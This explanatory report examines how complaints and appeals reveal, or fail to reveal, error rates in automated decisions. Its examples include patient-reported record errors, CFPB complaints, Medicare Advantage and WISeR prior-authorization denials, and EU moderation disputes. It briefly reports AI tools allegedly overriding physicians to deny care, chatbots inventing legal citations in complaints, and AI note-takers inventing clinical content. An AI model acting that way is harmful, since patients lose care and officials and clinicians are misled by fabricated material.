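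At first sight, patients were right about seven times in ten. The other reports may still have described real events but named the wrong cause. A patient might accurately describe a miserable night but blame the treatment when the illness was responsible. A refused loan applicant could make the same mistake in blaming an algorithm.

Another Massachusetts study, published by Joel Weissman and colleagues in 2008, compared interviews with hospital records for 998 patients. Physicians found at least one adverse event in 23 percent of the patients using the interviews and in 11 percent using the records. The two methods often identified different patients. The interviews also revealed 21 serious and preventable events that were missing from the records, according to *Patients reveal adverse events in the hospital that are not documented*, a summary of the study. Some of these happened after the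 patient had gone home, so hospital staff were not there to record them.

An investigator who judged the reports only by the hospital record would have marked the reports of those 21 events as false. The lender would make the same mistake if it checked the courier's complaint against the disputed credit file instead of bank statements.

Patients can also find mistakes in the record itself. *Frequency and Types of Patient-Reported Errors in Electronic Health Record Ambulatory Care* (Bell, Delbanco and colleagues, 2020) reports a survey of 22,889 people at three American health systems who had read notes from their medical visits. About 21 percent said they had found a mistake, and 42 percent of those considered it serious. The survey asked whether they had ever found a mistake, and half of them had read at least four notes, so the 21 percent is not the share of notes that contained one.

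Bell and colleagues did not check these reports against the records, but many were specific enough for a clinic to check. A pianist had seen a doctor about hand pain, but the note recorded no hand pain. Another patient noticed that a summary listed two cancerous lymph nodes where the detailed laboratory report listed three, which changed the treatment. Of the 356 people who described a very serious mistake in enough detail to classify, 23 had found notes about the wrong patient. One wrote that a transplant centre had mixed up their records with those of someone with the same name, which is almost exactly what happened to the courier.

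Some patients were better able than others to find mistakes. Among people who worked in health care, 31 percent reported one, compared with 19 percent of those who didn't. The figure was 26 percent for people with a master's degree or doctorate and 12 percent for people who had not gone beyond high school. Differences in the notes could explain part of this, and people with medical training may object to trivial things. But many patients probably overlook mistakes they don't have the knowledge to recognise.

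The survey took place in 2017, and AI did not write the notes it covered. Patients' first-hand knowledge of their symptoms and history should give them the same advantage in checking notes that AI drafts. The error rate may be different, because software that listens to the whole consultation could omit less than a hurried doctor but invent things the doctor would not.

Evaluations of AI note-takers have relied heavily on the clinicians who use them. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (2026) describes a 2024 pilot in which 31 physicians used the software for 7,545 notes and checked 356 of them for omissions, invented content and other errors. In *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* (2026), clinicians audited a random selection of their own notes and found that invented content and omissions were infrequent. But a clinician who has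 forgotten what the patient said about an allergy would have trouble noticing that the note leaves it out.

Patients will correct their notes if the software lets them. *Patient Use of a Comment Function in Electronic Health Records* (2026) analysed 1,655 comments that patients had attached to their records. Of these, 590 pointed out errors or missing information, made corrections, or expressed disagreement. One patient wrote that the problem was in the left foot, not the right. A hospital with an AI note-taker could invite such comments on a random sample of notes and, if it keeps recordings of visits, check each comment against the recording to see whether the patient was right. Comparing the recording with the software's draft and the clinician's final version would show whether the software or the clinician had made the mistake.

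### Six million complaints

The patients in these studies had no obvious reason to invent a problem. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which regulates consumer finance in the United States, receives complaints on a much larger scale. Many complainants want something specific in return.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) received about 352,400 complaints in 2019, 1.66 million in 2023 and 6.6 million in 2025, according to its *Consumer Response Annual Report* (2026). In 2025, 88 percent of complaints were about credit and other consumer reports, and the most common issue was incorrect information. The CFPB sends most complaints to the company concerned, which normally has 15 days to respond, but it does not investigate whether each complaint is true.

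The nineteenfold growth in complaints over six years can't all come from credit files becoming less accurate. Part of it comes from how the CFPB counts complaints, because one session on its website can produce complaints against up to four companies, and people now return more often. The CFPB also attributes the growth to firms that charge people to repair their credit, advice on social media, and AI tools that make complaints easy to write and send.

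Complaint rates also vary widely by state. Georgia produced the most complaints per person, roughly one for every 21 people using the 2020 census, and Vermont produced the fewest, roughly one for every 460. The same three national bureaus keep files on people in both states. Georgians may well have more errors in their files, or more debts to dispute, but a 22-fold difference mostly reflects how readily people complain.

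Companies' responses don't reliably show how many complaints are justified. In 2025 companies closed 40 percent of credit-reporting complaints with "non-monetary relief", which usually means that they corrected or removed something, and 51 percent with an explanation only. But a bureau may remove an entry because its supplier didn't confirm it in time, or because removing it is cheaper than arguing. Companies also choose the category themselves, and Goodwin's *The Bureau Moves to Clean Up a Complaint System* (2026), an article by a law firm, reports that the CFPB found them applying the "non-monetary relief" category inconsistently.

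The other complaints weren't necessarily wrong either. In 88 percent of the credit-reporting complaints, people said they had already tried to resolve the problem with the company, although the CFPB notes that companies' own figures differ. If those people were telling the truth, most of the easy mistakes had been fixed before anyone complained to the CFPB. That could be one reason the 40 percent is so much lower than the 79 percent of the FTC's participants who got a change. The large number of copied complaints is another possible reason.

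### Copied, fraudulent and AI-written complaints

Until August 2026 the CFPB published the text of a complaint if the person agreed, so outsiders could look for copies. Frank on Fraud's *How Copy-Paste Credit Washers Wrecked The CFPB Database* (2026), a post on a financial fraud blog, used Anthropic's Claude Fable model to compare 3.8 million of these texts. About 43 percent matched at least one other complaint word for word. The share rose from 3.2 percent for 2015 to 59.3 percent for 2025. One text, a privacy notice citing a federal law, appeared 93,287 times, and 30,110 of those copies contained the same grammatical error. Sellers offered it online in packages for $5 to $15.

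Copied complaints are poor evidence of a pattern, but they can still be true. The FTC publishes a sample letter for disputing credit errors, and honest people who use it will send nearly the same words. An investigator should compare the details that a template can't supply, such as account numbers and dates. If forty letters with the same wording each identified a different stranger's debt on a report from the same bureau, they would be strong evidence of a fault at that bureau.

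Frank on Fraud concludes that people use templates because they work. Companies gave non-monetary relief in 45.8 percent of templated complaints, compared with 20.6 percent of all complaints. The subject of the complaint may account for much of this gap. Templated complaints are mostly about credit reports. In 2025, companies gave such relief in 40 percent of credit-reporting complaints, but only 5 percent of those about checking or savings accounts and 3 percent of those about mortgages. A fairer test would compare templated and original complaints about the same kind of credit-report entry at the same bureau.

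A popular template could also make the lender's complaints less informative. If a fifth of all refused applicants used it, regardless of the merits of their case, the lender would receive 600 complaints, of which 120 would be right. That is one in five, the same as for refusals chosen at random, so the likelihood ratio would be 1 instead of 2, and the complaints would no longer help the lender decide which refusals to check. It would find four times as many wrong refusals as it did with 30 correct reports, but checking all the complaints would cost $60,000 and recover loans worth $36,000.

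In 2025, companies returned about 469,800 complaints to the CFPB because they suspected the consumer of fraud, roughly 8 percent of all the complaints they had received through it. This figure is hard to accept as a measure of fraud because one national credit bureau accounted for more than 90 percent of the returns. People often complain to several bureaus about the same debt, so the other two national bureaus must have received many similar complaints, yet all other companies together returned fewer than 47,000 for suspected fraud. The bureau may have better ways of detecting fraud, or it may apply the label more freely. It also has an incentive to apply the label, because a company that returns a complaint as suspected fraud doesn't have to resolve it, and the CFPB doesn't publish it.

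With AI, writing a new complaint is almost as easy as copying one. In November 2026, TechRadar's *Everyone's got a free lawyer* described British councils and other public bodies struggling with more and longer complaints, which many officials blamed on chatbots. Some complaints cited sources that were irrelevant or did not exist. An invented legal reference is weak evidence about whether the council missed a bin collection or refused a benefit, but an official still has to spend time finding out.

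Chatbots could also help people who would otherwise stay silent. An applicant who struggles with a form in English can describe the problem to a chatbot in another language and get a clear letter. A complaints desk that rejected anything that sounded like AI would lose those reports along with the spurious ones. Chatbots also undermine the simplest test for copying, since they can word one complaint in a thousand ways, but checking a sample of complaints against documents would still work.

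### Filtering complaints

The CFPB has responded by making complaints harder to file. Goodwin describes changes announced in June 2026 that the CFPB developed with the three national credit bureaus and other companies. New accounts need a verified email address and mobile number, and third parties must disclose their role. Notices tell people to dispute an error with the credit bureau before complaining to the CFPB.

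Barriers like these can raise the share of complaints that are correct while also deterring some correct ones. If the lender adds an identity check that deters 50 of the 60 people with mistaken complaints and 10 of the 30 with correct ones, it will receive 30 complaints, of which 20 are correct. The share of correct complaints doubles to two-thirds, but the number of wrong refusals that come to light falls by a third. The barrier does harm if the lender would have checked all 90 complaints, but it helps if the lender would have ignored them as too many to handle.

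On 14 August 2026 the CFPB also stopped publishing complaint texts and the accompanying charts. It had published the texts since 2015, according to the ABA Banking Journal's *CFPB ends publication of consumer complaint narratives* (2026). The CFPB argued that the texts were unverified, one-sided and unrepresentative, and that they could mislead consumers and harm companies' reputations. It still collects complaints, shares them with other agencies and discloses some data on request. It has promised to keep the old texts in its public reading room.

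The finance industry had long wanted this. A lenders' trade group told the CFPB that complaints often had no basis in fact, according to JD Supra's *Consumer Financial Services Bites of the Month* (2026). Consumer Finance Monitor (2026), a legal blog on the industry, adds that some complaints named the wrong company and that consumer groups and politicians had often treated complaints as though someone had vetted them.

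Consumer advocates replied that the decision protects companies from scrutiny. The National Consumer Law Center's *Trump Administration Removes Consumer Reports from Public Database* (2026) collects their statements. Adam Rust of the Consumer Federation of America said that law enforcement, Congress and the press learn from the texts what is going wrong in their communities. Mike Litt of PIRG, a consumer group, argued that companies fix problems because complaints are public, and said that nearly six million people had received some kind of relief. That number calls for the same caution as the 40 percent, because it would include people who used a template to remove a debt they really owed.

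The CFPB is right that its complaints can't show how common a problem is. But the totals, which it still publishes, have the same limitation, and the texts are more useful. They show what people say went wrong, and they allowed an outsider to discover how many complaints were copies. The CFPB could have dealt with much of the problem by marking the duplicates and stating prominently that nobody had verified the claims. Ending publication of the texts doesn't reduce the number of bad complaints that companies and officials have to read.

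### Complaints and enforcement

Regulators act as though complaints are useful. The FTC puts the complaints it receives into a database that more than 2,000 law enforcement agencies can search. The CFPB apparently uses complaints to monitor risk and set its priorities, since it says that fraudulent ones interfere with both. According to the newsletter Cobalt Intelligence, 22 state attorneys general sued in December 2025, partly to protect their access to complaint data.

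It is harder to show that complaints lead to particular cases. In 2012 the FTC took action against HireRight, a company that checks job applicants' backgrounds. It alleged that HireRight had put the wrong person's records in numerous reports, and that people had lost job opportunities because of its failures. HireRight agreed to pay a $2.6 million penalty. Affected people could have reported these problems, which are like the courier's, but Mithal's account of the case doesn't trace it to complaints.

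The same testimony describes an investigation that did not depend on complaints. FTC staff approached dozens of data brokers to see whether they would sell personal information for decisions about jobs, credit or insurance. Ten companies seemed willing to sell it without following the law on accuracy and disputes, and the FTC sent them warning letters. People whose data a broker sells may never learn that the broker exists, so complaints would have been a poor way to find these companies.

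Enforcement can also produce complaints. Early in 2025, complaints about checking and savings accounts spiked after the CFPB announced several enforcement cases. People may have learned from the publicity that they were victims, or been reminded that they could complain. To show that complaints prompt enforcement, one therefore has to count only the complaints that arrived before the investigation became public.

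## Appeals and overturned decisions

The CFPB forwards complaints without deciding whether they are justified, but an appeal goes to someone who decides the case again. An appeal therefore produces a ruling as well as a complaint. Many organisations already count their appeals and reversals, and both critics and defenders of AI systems often quote the totals.

Suppose the lender has a careful employee check the documents and make a new decision whenever a refused applicant complains. As before, 90 of the 3,000 refused applicants complain, and the 30 of them who were wrongly refused win their appeals. The appeal rate, *a*, is the share of refusals that applicants appeal, here 90 ÷ 3,000, or 3 percent. The overturn rate, *v*, is the share of appealed refusals that the lender reverses, here 30 ÷ 90, or 33 percent.

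### What the two rates can show

Assume for now that every reversed refusal was wrong and every upheld refusal was right. The lender then knows the truth about 90 cases and nothing about the other 2,910. If *u* is the share of unappealed refusals that are wrong, the share of all refusals that are wrong is

*a* × *v* + (1 − *a*) × *u*.

Since *u* could be anything from 0 to 1, the overall error rate lies between *a* × *v* and *a* × *v* + (1 − *a*). For the lender, the range is 1 percent to 98 percent. The true rate is 20 percent, because 570 of the unappealed refusals are also wrong, but the appeals would look the same if it were 2 percent or 90 percent.

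The gap between the two bounds is always 1 − *a*, so only a higher appeal rate can narrow it. Even if half of all refused applicants appealed, the lender's bounds would still be 50 percentage points apart.

A lender that wants to look good can quote the lower bound and say that only 1 percent of its refusals were mistaken, as if everyone who didn't appeal had agreed with the decision. A critic can quote the overturn rate and say that a third of refusals are wrong, which is true only if people who didn't appeal were wrongly refused as often as those who did. The overturn rate can also change a great deal while the model stays the same, for example if a popular appeal template or a new identity check changes who appeals.

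| Who appeals | Appeals | Reversals | Overturn rate | True share of wrong refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The usual applicants | 90 | 30 | 33% | 20% |
| A fifth of all applicants, using a template | 600 | 120 | 20% | 20% |
| Only those who pass an identity check | 30 | 20 | 67% | 20% |

The overturn rate in the second row matches the true share of refusals that were wrong because rightly and wrongly refused applicants were equally likely to use the template. A lender whose overturn rate doubled after it added the identity check might think its model had got worse, when the check had only discouraged weak appeals.

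The lender can narrow the range by rechecking a random sample of the refusals nobody appealed, since it has already paid to review the other 90. Suppose it rechecks 200 of the 2,910 by phone, as in the earlier survey, and finds that 39, or 19.5 percent, were wrongly refused, with a margin of error of 5.5 points. The formula then gives an overall error rate of about 20 percent, with a range of roughly 15 to 25 percent instead of 1 to 98. The checks cost $20,000 and recover loans worth $11,700. Even a sample of 50 would narrow the range to about 22 points.

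### When the verdict misleads

The calculation so far has counted every reversal by the reviewers as an error by the model. But reversals often follow new evidence that the model had not seen. The courier, for example, would win an appeal by producing bank statements and a corrected credit file. Of the 30 successful applicants, 20 had someone else's default on their files. An evaluator judging the model alone would exclude those 20 and count only ten reversals, so the lower bound would fall from 1 percent to a third of 1 percent.

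The lender could distinguish the two kinds of reversal by having reviewers record whether they relied on new evidence. But new evidence doesn't always excuse the original decision. If the application form never asked for bank statements, the lender is responsible for not having them.

Reviewers can also be too reluctant to disagree with the model. A reviewer who sees a low score may look for reasons to justify it, and one who rereads the same faulty credit file will uphold the refusal in good faith. If upheld refusals can be wrong, the upper bound rises to 100 percent. This makes little difference for the lender, which upheld only 60 refusals, but a large one for an organisation where most people appeal and most lose. To test for deference, the lender could hide the model's score and decision from reviewers in a random half of appeals. If reviewers reverse more refusals in that half, seeing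 the score and decision probably influences them in the other half.

When an organisation corrects its most obvious mistakes before they become formal appeals, its overturn rate falls. Some readers will conclude that it handles appeals worse, and others that it makes better decisions. Suppose the lender receives 90 complaints, of which 30 are justified. If all 90 go to formal appeal and those 30 succeed, the overturn rate is 33 percent. If the helpline first settles 20 of the justified complaints over the phone, 70 go to appeal and 10 succeed, so the rate is 14 percent, although the same 30 people get their loans.

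A more cynical lender could predict which applicants are likely to appeal and check only their refusals before sending them out. Fewer of its decisions would be overturned, but the remaining mistakes would fall mainly on people who don't appeal.

### Denied care in Medicare Advantage

The largest set of appeal statistics that may be connected to AI comes from American health insurance. Medicare is the public insurance programme for older people and some disabled people, and private insurers run a version of it called Medicare Advantage. Doctors have to get the insurer's approval in advance for many expensive services, a step called prior authorization. Some insurers use AI to review these requests.

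Medicare Advantage insurers fully or partly denied 4.1 million (7.7 percent) of the 52.8 million prior authorization requests they decided in 2024, according to *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), by the health policy research organisation KFF. Patients and their doctors appealed 11.5 percent of the denials, and 80.7 percent of those appeals succeeded at least partly. If each successful appeal means the denial was wrong, between 9 and 98 percent of all denials were wrong, depending on how many of the unappealed ones were. The lower bound is about 380,000 denials.

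As with the lender's complaints, the insurers' error rate depends on how much more likely people are to appeal a wrong denial than a right one, so the overturn rate alone doesn't show that insurers get four denials in five wrong. If people are twice as likely to appeal a wrong denial, an overturn rate of 80.7 percent corresponds to an error rate of about 68 percent. If they are ten times as likely, the error rate is about 29 percent. Doctors' offices often know from experience which denials they can get reversed, so a ratio of ten is quite possible, but the published figures don't include this ratio.

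Differences between insurers are also hard to interpret. Patients and doctors appealed 1.6 percent of denials at Kaiser, which mostly runs its own hospitals, and 19.9 percent at CVS. Kaiser reversed 51 percent of its appealed denials, and Centene reversed 95.5 percent. Centene also had the second-highest denial rate, which is consistent with denying requests too readily. KFF points out that a high overturn rate could instead mean that the original requests lacked the required documents. Either way, patients who eventually got their treatment may have waited longer for it.

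A new federal rule made insurers publish their results for 2025, but it doesn't require them to publish the number of appeals. Without the appeal rate nobody can calculate the bounds, and an insurer that reports reversing 0 percent of appealed denials may not have received any appeals. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) collected the results from the largest companies. In Medicare Advantage, these companies denied 12 percent of standard requests and reversed 67 percent of the denials that people appealed. The denial rate is much higher than the 2024 figure and the overturn rate is lower, but the two years aren't directly comparable because the newer figures leave out smaller insurers and urgent requests, and KFF weighted them by enrolment.

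The same data give a reason to suspect that some reversals are strategic. When a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds its own denial, the case automatically goes to an independent reviewer. Insurers reversed 47 percent of appealed denials in Medicaid managed care, which covers people on low incomes, and 43 percent in the Affordable Care Act insurance marketplaces, neither of which has this automatic step. The inspector general of the US health department has suggested that the prospect of outside review may encourage Medicare Advantage insurers to look at appeals more closely.

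If closer reading explains the gap, the extra reversals are good evidence of errors, and the other two programmes are probably upholding many bad denials. But an insurer might also give in because defending a denial to an outsider is more trouble than paying for the treatment. The three programmes also cover different patients and services, so we can't tell from the comparison which explanation is right.

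### Nursing-facility denials

The HHS inspector general's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* examines requests to admit patients to skilled nursing facilities, which provide nursing and therapy after an illness, injury or operation. In June 2024, 19 companies denied 12 percent of these requests. Patients and their doctors appealed 18 percent of the denials, and the companies reversed 95 percent of the denials that were appealed. The companies covered about 86 percent of Medicare Advantage enrollees, according to PALTmed's *OIG Report Finds Medicare Advantage Plans Overturned 95% Appealed SNF Admission Denials* (2026), a summary by a medical association.

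| Denials | Share appealed | Share of appeals overturned | Possible share of wrong denials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage, all services, 2024 | 11.5% | 80.7% | 9% to 98% |
| Medicare Advantage, nursing facilities, June 2024 | 18% | 95% | 17% to 99% |
| Traditional Medicare, limited services, 2022 | 6.4% | 28.7% | 2% to 95% |

The last column assumes that reversals mark errors. The ranges overlap almost completely, so the table doesn't prove that nursing-facility denials are wrong more often than the others, despite the gap between 95 and 28.7 percent. The nursing-facility figures do establish a fairly high minimum, because the issuing company reversed at least one denial in six. HHS OIG drew a suitably limited conclusion, that some patients had initially been denied necessary care and that the denials nobody appealed were a cause for concern. Physicians could resolve much of that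 concern by reviewing a random sample of the 82 percent of denials that weren't appealed.

Overturn rates also vary greatly by service. HHS OIG's *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care* found that the same companies reversed only 36 percent of appealed denials for long-term care hospitals. So an insurer's overall rate depends partly on which kinds of treatment its members appeal.

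One contractor, naviHealth, processed half of the nursing-facility requests. It denied 14 percent of them, compared with 11 percent when insurers processed requests themselves and 9 percent for other contractors. Insurers later reversed 97 percent of the naviHealth denials that were appealed. naviHealth belongs to UnitedHealth Group, the largest Medicare Advantage insurer. UnitedHealth reversed 99.7 percent of its own nursing-facility denials that were appealed, according to *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials* in the trade publication Becker's.

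When 99.7 percent of appeals succeed, their outcomes barely distinguish one case from another. UnitedHealth may have denied many valid requests, or it may have decided to approve almost anyone who appealed. Either policy would save money on patients who needed the care but didn't appeal. However, the inspector general's figures don't record what part AI played in these denials, and overworked staff using a checklist could just as easily produce a high overturn rate.

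### The lawsuit over nH Predict

naviHealth is also the company behind nH Predict, software that forecasts how many days of care a patient will need after leaving hospital. The families of two deceased UnitedHealth members sued over it in 2023. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) summarises their allegation, which is that UnitedHealth and naviHealth used the program to deny coverage that the insurance agreements promised. The families also allege that the tool overrode physicians' decisions.

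UnitedHealth denies this. A spokesperson for its subsidiary Optum said that the tool "is not used to make coverage determinations", as quoted in Becker's *Judge denies UnitedHealth’s bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*. The company says nH Predict helps staff tell families and care providers what support a patient may need, and that coverage depends on Medicare's criteria and the patient's plan.

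An investigation by the health news outlet STAT complicates that defence. According to InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge*, STAT claimed that internal documents showed managers setting staff a goal of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1 percent of the length the algorithm projected. For a forecast of 20 days, 1 percent is less than five hours. If the goal applied to each patient, staff had almost no room for judgment, whatever the tool's official role. The goal would have been looser as an average over many patients, because long stays could offset short ones.

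The court let some of the claims proceed in February 2025 but has not decided who is right. In March 2026 a magistrate judge ordered UnitedHealth to produce documents, granting at least part of the families' request in six of seven categories, according to Becker's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*. The families want to represent other members as a class, and the *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (US District Court for the District of Minnesota, 2026) gave them until 14 September to submit supporting expert evidence.

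By August the two sides were arguing over money. In the *Plaintiffs' Response to Motion to Amend* (2026), the families opposed UnitedHealth's late attempt to add a "filed-rate" defence, which relies on a doctrine that limits courts' power to question prices a regulator has approved. One measure of damages the families propose is how much members overpaid for insurance that was worth less than UnitedHealth had promised. None of these steps involved a finding that nH Predict caused a denial, or that any particular denial was wrong.

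naviHealth's 97 percent overturn rate doesn't fill that gap, because the inspector general counted requests to enter a nursing facility, while the STAT report was about how long patients stayed in rehabilitation. Even for the same patients, an overturn rate couldn't separate the forecast's influence on the reviewer from everything else that influenced the decision. The documents might help isolate the forecast's influence. If coverage usually ended on the forecast day, even for patients whose medical notes showed slower recovery, the families would have strong evidence that staff followed the tool. If the end dates matched the notes and often differed from the forecast, UnitedHealth's account would be more plausible.

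### Medicare's WISeR pilot

A newer programme uses AI as official policy, but it is still unclear how much the AI influences individual decisions. Since January 2026, patients in traditional Medicare in six states have needed advance approval for more than a dozen procedures, including steroid injections for back pain and some nerve stimulators, under a pilot called Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR). Six private companies review the requests with AI, and the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, requires a human clinician to review every denial.

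The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, sued CMS for records about WISeR and published about 1,000 pages of them in September. Two of the companies had denied more than 20,000 requests in the first three months. One of them, Virtix, which covers Washington state, denied more than it approved. Companies were supposed to answer within 72 hours, but one request went unanswered for 83 days.

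In *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare’s AI Experiment*, Cohen and Guariglia (2026) announced a second release of over 800 pages in October. The release included letters from CMS to four of the six companies. Hanson (2026) examined these letters for Newsweek in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear Care Cuts*. CMS told Genzeon, the New Jersey company, that 459 cases were waiting for a decision letter. It told Zyter, in Arizona, that the company had sent no decision letters to doctors or patients. Virtix had sent some blank or incomplete letters, and CMS mentioned "denial patterns that raise questions".

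These failures affect the appeal figures because a patient who gets no letter has nothing to appeal, and a doctor who gets a blank one doesn't know which point to contest. A low appeal rate from Arizona in those weeks would be evidence about Zyter's handling of letters, not about its decisions. Genzeon accepted responsibility and said it had mostly fixed the causes of its backlog. Zyter said its problems were technical and hadn't affected clinical reviews.

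WISeR also ties companies' pay to appeals. The companies earn a share of the money Medicare saves when a request does not lead to a paid claim, but they lose their payment for a case if the patient wins on appeal, which in principle discourages bad denials. But if people appealed WISeR denials, and won, as often as they did for the few services that needed prior authorization in traditional Medicare in 2022, a company would lose its payment on fewer than 2 in 100 denials. Poor quality scores reduce payments by only 5 to 10 percent, according to the guide that EFF obtained. The arrangement would discourage bad denials much more if CMS also checked a random sample of unappealed denials and took back the payment for each wrong one.

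Hanson rightly notes that the letters don't establish that patients lost necessary care. But doctors told CMS that patients in Ohio were crying in pain while they waited, and a survey of 16 hospitals in Washington found that approval alone was taking four to eight weeks for procedures that patients used to get in about two. These accounts describe delays and don't establish whether the denials were medically wrong.

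Many patients may never have been denied a treatment because their doctors didn't request it. *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care* (2026), by Levin-Scherz, a physician who writes about employers' health plans, summarises a study by Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett. In the pilot's first six months, steroid injections into the spine fell by about 15 percent relative to other states, and the other targeted services by about 20 percent. Untargeted services didn't change significantly. CMS chose procedures that it considers prone to waste, so it may have wanted much of this reduction. But when a doctor stops proposing an injection to avoid the paperwork, there is no request, denial or appeal, so the rates discussed so far leave out any patient who would have benefited from it.

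The AI's contribution to any of this is largely unknown. EFF says little information is available about how the algorithms work or what data the companies trained them on. In Ohio, the company Innovaccer told CMS before the launch that its software wasn't ready and would automatically approve every request until it was. Those approvals don't show how well an AI judges medical need.

According to the American Academy of Sleep Medicine, a Washington Post analysis found that 62 percent of requests in Texas were approved at first, rising to 84 percent after human review. If both percentages cover the same requests, human reviewers approved 22 of every 38 that weren't approved at first. The software may be poor, or it may be designed to approve the easy cases and leave the rest to clinicians, in which case the 38 percent weren't really denied.

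Outsiders have had trouble getting better numbers. For *AI-Driven Pilot Program Delays Access to Care for Americans*, Think Global Health asked the six companies about their decisions, and the ones in Oklahoma and Texas referred it to CMS. Healthcare Dive reported that members of Congress asked CMS in June how many denials were reversed after doctors spoke to a reviewer. An overturn rate would leave out these reversals because they happen before a formal appeal.

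To measure the AI's role, CMS would need a record of what the software recommended for each request, what the clinician decided, and how any appeal ended. If clinicians nearly always accepted recommended denials and appeal reviewers often overturned them, this would suggest that the clinicians were deferring to the software.

### Moderation disputes in Europe

The European Union's Digital Services Act gives people two ways to challenge a platform's decision about a post or an account. They can appeal to the platform for free, and the platform can't use software alone to decide the appeal. They can also go to an independent dispute body certified by a national regulator. Both routes are open to the person whose post was removed and to someone who reported a post that stayed up. If a platform corrects its clearest mistakes in the internal appeal, the outside body will get harder cases, much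 like the lender's formal appeals after the helpline has dealt with the easy ones.

One such body, Appeals Centre Europe, handles disputes about Facebook, Instagram, Pinterest, Threads, TikTok and YouTube. According to its *Transparency Report* (2026), it received more than 24,000 disputes in the year to March 2026, of which about 12,400 were eligible. It had issued about 10,300 decisions by the end of that period.

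| Outcome | Decisions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| For the user by default, without seeing the content | 7,378 | 72% |
| Platform overturned after review | 1,714 | 17% |
| Platform upheld after review | 1,193 | 12% |

A default occurs when the platform doesn't supply the disputed content within 30 days. The centre may then decide for the user without anyone having looked at the post. Counting defaults as reversals would give an overturn rate of 88 percent, compared with 59 percent among the 2,907 cases that someone reviewed. Depending on how review would have decided the defaults, the platforms were wrong in anywhere from 17 to 88 percent of the decided disputes. That range covers only disputes people brought to the centre, not the far larger number of moderation decisions that nobody took there.

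Defaults are most common in disputes over suspended accounts, where users have the most to lose. Individuals submitted more than 5,000 eligible disputes about suspensions, but the centre could review fewer than 150. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, supplied the content in fewer than 100 of over 4,600 cases. The centre sided with the user in 35 percent of the suspensions it reviewed. That figure would be too low for suspension disputes as a whole if platforms were more likely to send content when they had a strong case. The centre also reports a more mundane problem, which is that platforms sometimes say they can't find the post, even when the user has supplied all the agreed details.

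The centre overturned platforms' decisions in 52 percent of nearly 600 reviewed cases about removed posts and 63 percent of more than 2,100 about posts left up. About two-thirds of the cases about posts left up concerned alleged hate speech, where the centre overturned the platform 70 percent of the time. Without hate speech, the rate for posts left up falls to about 48 percent, slightly below the rate for removals, so the higher overall rate doesn't show that platforms are too lenient more often than they are too strict.

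Organisations brought many of the hate-speech cases. Three civil-society groups brought more than 1,000 of the reviewed disputes and won 68 percent of them. digiQ, a Slovak online-safety association, won 84 percent. Such groups know the platforms' rules and have good reason to choose clear violations, partly because they are collecting evidence for regulators. After a football match between Liverpool and Galatasaray, another organisation submitted hundreds of disputes about racist abuse on Instagram, and the centre overturned Meta's decision in all 20 that it had reviewed. Those 20 cases are convincing evidence that Meta left up abuse its own rules forbid, but 100 percent would be far too high an estimate of how often Instagram's moderation is wrong.

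The centre reviews whether a platform applied its own policies correctly, so a person can lose a dispute because the policy itself is bad. In the same way, a lender's reviewer would uphold a refusal that followed an unreasonable lending rule. The centre's decisions also aren't binding, so winning a dispute may not change anything.

It is also unclear how many of these mistakes an AI system made, because the centre doesn't break down its results by whether software or a person made the original decision. It says that most of digiQ's disputes involved Slovak posts that had either escaped automated filters or never been assessed. A classifier made a mistake only on the posts that escaped filters. Platforms must tell people whose posts they remove whether they used automated means. If dispute bodies recorded this, they could compare reversal rates for automated and human removals, although people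 who dispute automated removals may differ from those who dispute human ones.

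## From separate reports to a finding about the system

The lender's appeals desk could decide all 90 complaints correctly and still not notice that the model treats one kind of applicant worse than the rest. Suppose 36 of the 90 come from people under 30. That would be unremarkable if 40 percent of applicants were under 30. The complaints alone don't provide the denominator, which is the number of people in each group the system made a decision about.

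The lender has that number in its records. It still can't calculate an error rate, because it doesn't know how many people in each group it wrongly refused, but it can compare a group's share of complaints with its share of applications. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) turns this comparison into a statistical test. Some of the same researchers later proposed aggregated individual reporting.

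They write μ_G for a group's share of the reports and μ_G⁰ for its share of the reference population, which is everyone the system decided about. The test is whether

μ_G > β × μ_G⁰,

where β is a multiple that the administrator chooses. If people under 30 are 20 percent of the lender's applicants and send 40 percent of the complaints, their ratio is 2, and they exceed any β below that.

### From a share of reports to a rate of harm

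A ratio of 2 could mean that the model wrongly refuses young people twice as often as average, or that young people complain twice as readily. To separate these explanations, Dai and colleagues define the report-to-incidence ratio, ρ, as the number of reports divided by the number of people harmed. For the whole lender, ρ is 90 ÷ 600, or 0.15. Unlike the reporting rate, it counts every report, including the 60 mistaken ones.

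Of the 2,000 applicants under 30, 36 complained, which is 1.8 percent. Among all applicants, 0.9 percent did. Dividing one by the other gives 2 again, and this always equals μ_G ÷ μ_G⁰. A group's complaints per applicant are also its rate of harm multiplied by its own report-to-incidence ratio, ρ_G. Therefore

μ_G ÷ μ_G⁰ = relative risk × (ρ_G ÷ ρ),

where relative risk is the group's rate of harm divided by the rate for all applicants. If ρ_G is at most *b* times the average, and the group's share of reports is at least β times its share of applicants, its relative risk must be at least β ÷ *b*.

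| Largest plausible *b* | Relative risk of applicants under 30 | Wrongly refused applicants under 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | At least 2.0 | At least 240 |
| 1.25 | At least 1.6 | At least 192 |
| 2 | At least 1.0 | At least 120 |

The last column uses the true total of 600, which the lender doesn't know. If *b* could be as high as 2, the complaints are no evidence of excess harm, since 120 is the number of wrong refusals that 2,000 average applicants would suffer. The 90 complaints are the same in every row, so the lender needs other evidence to choose *b*.

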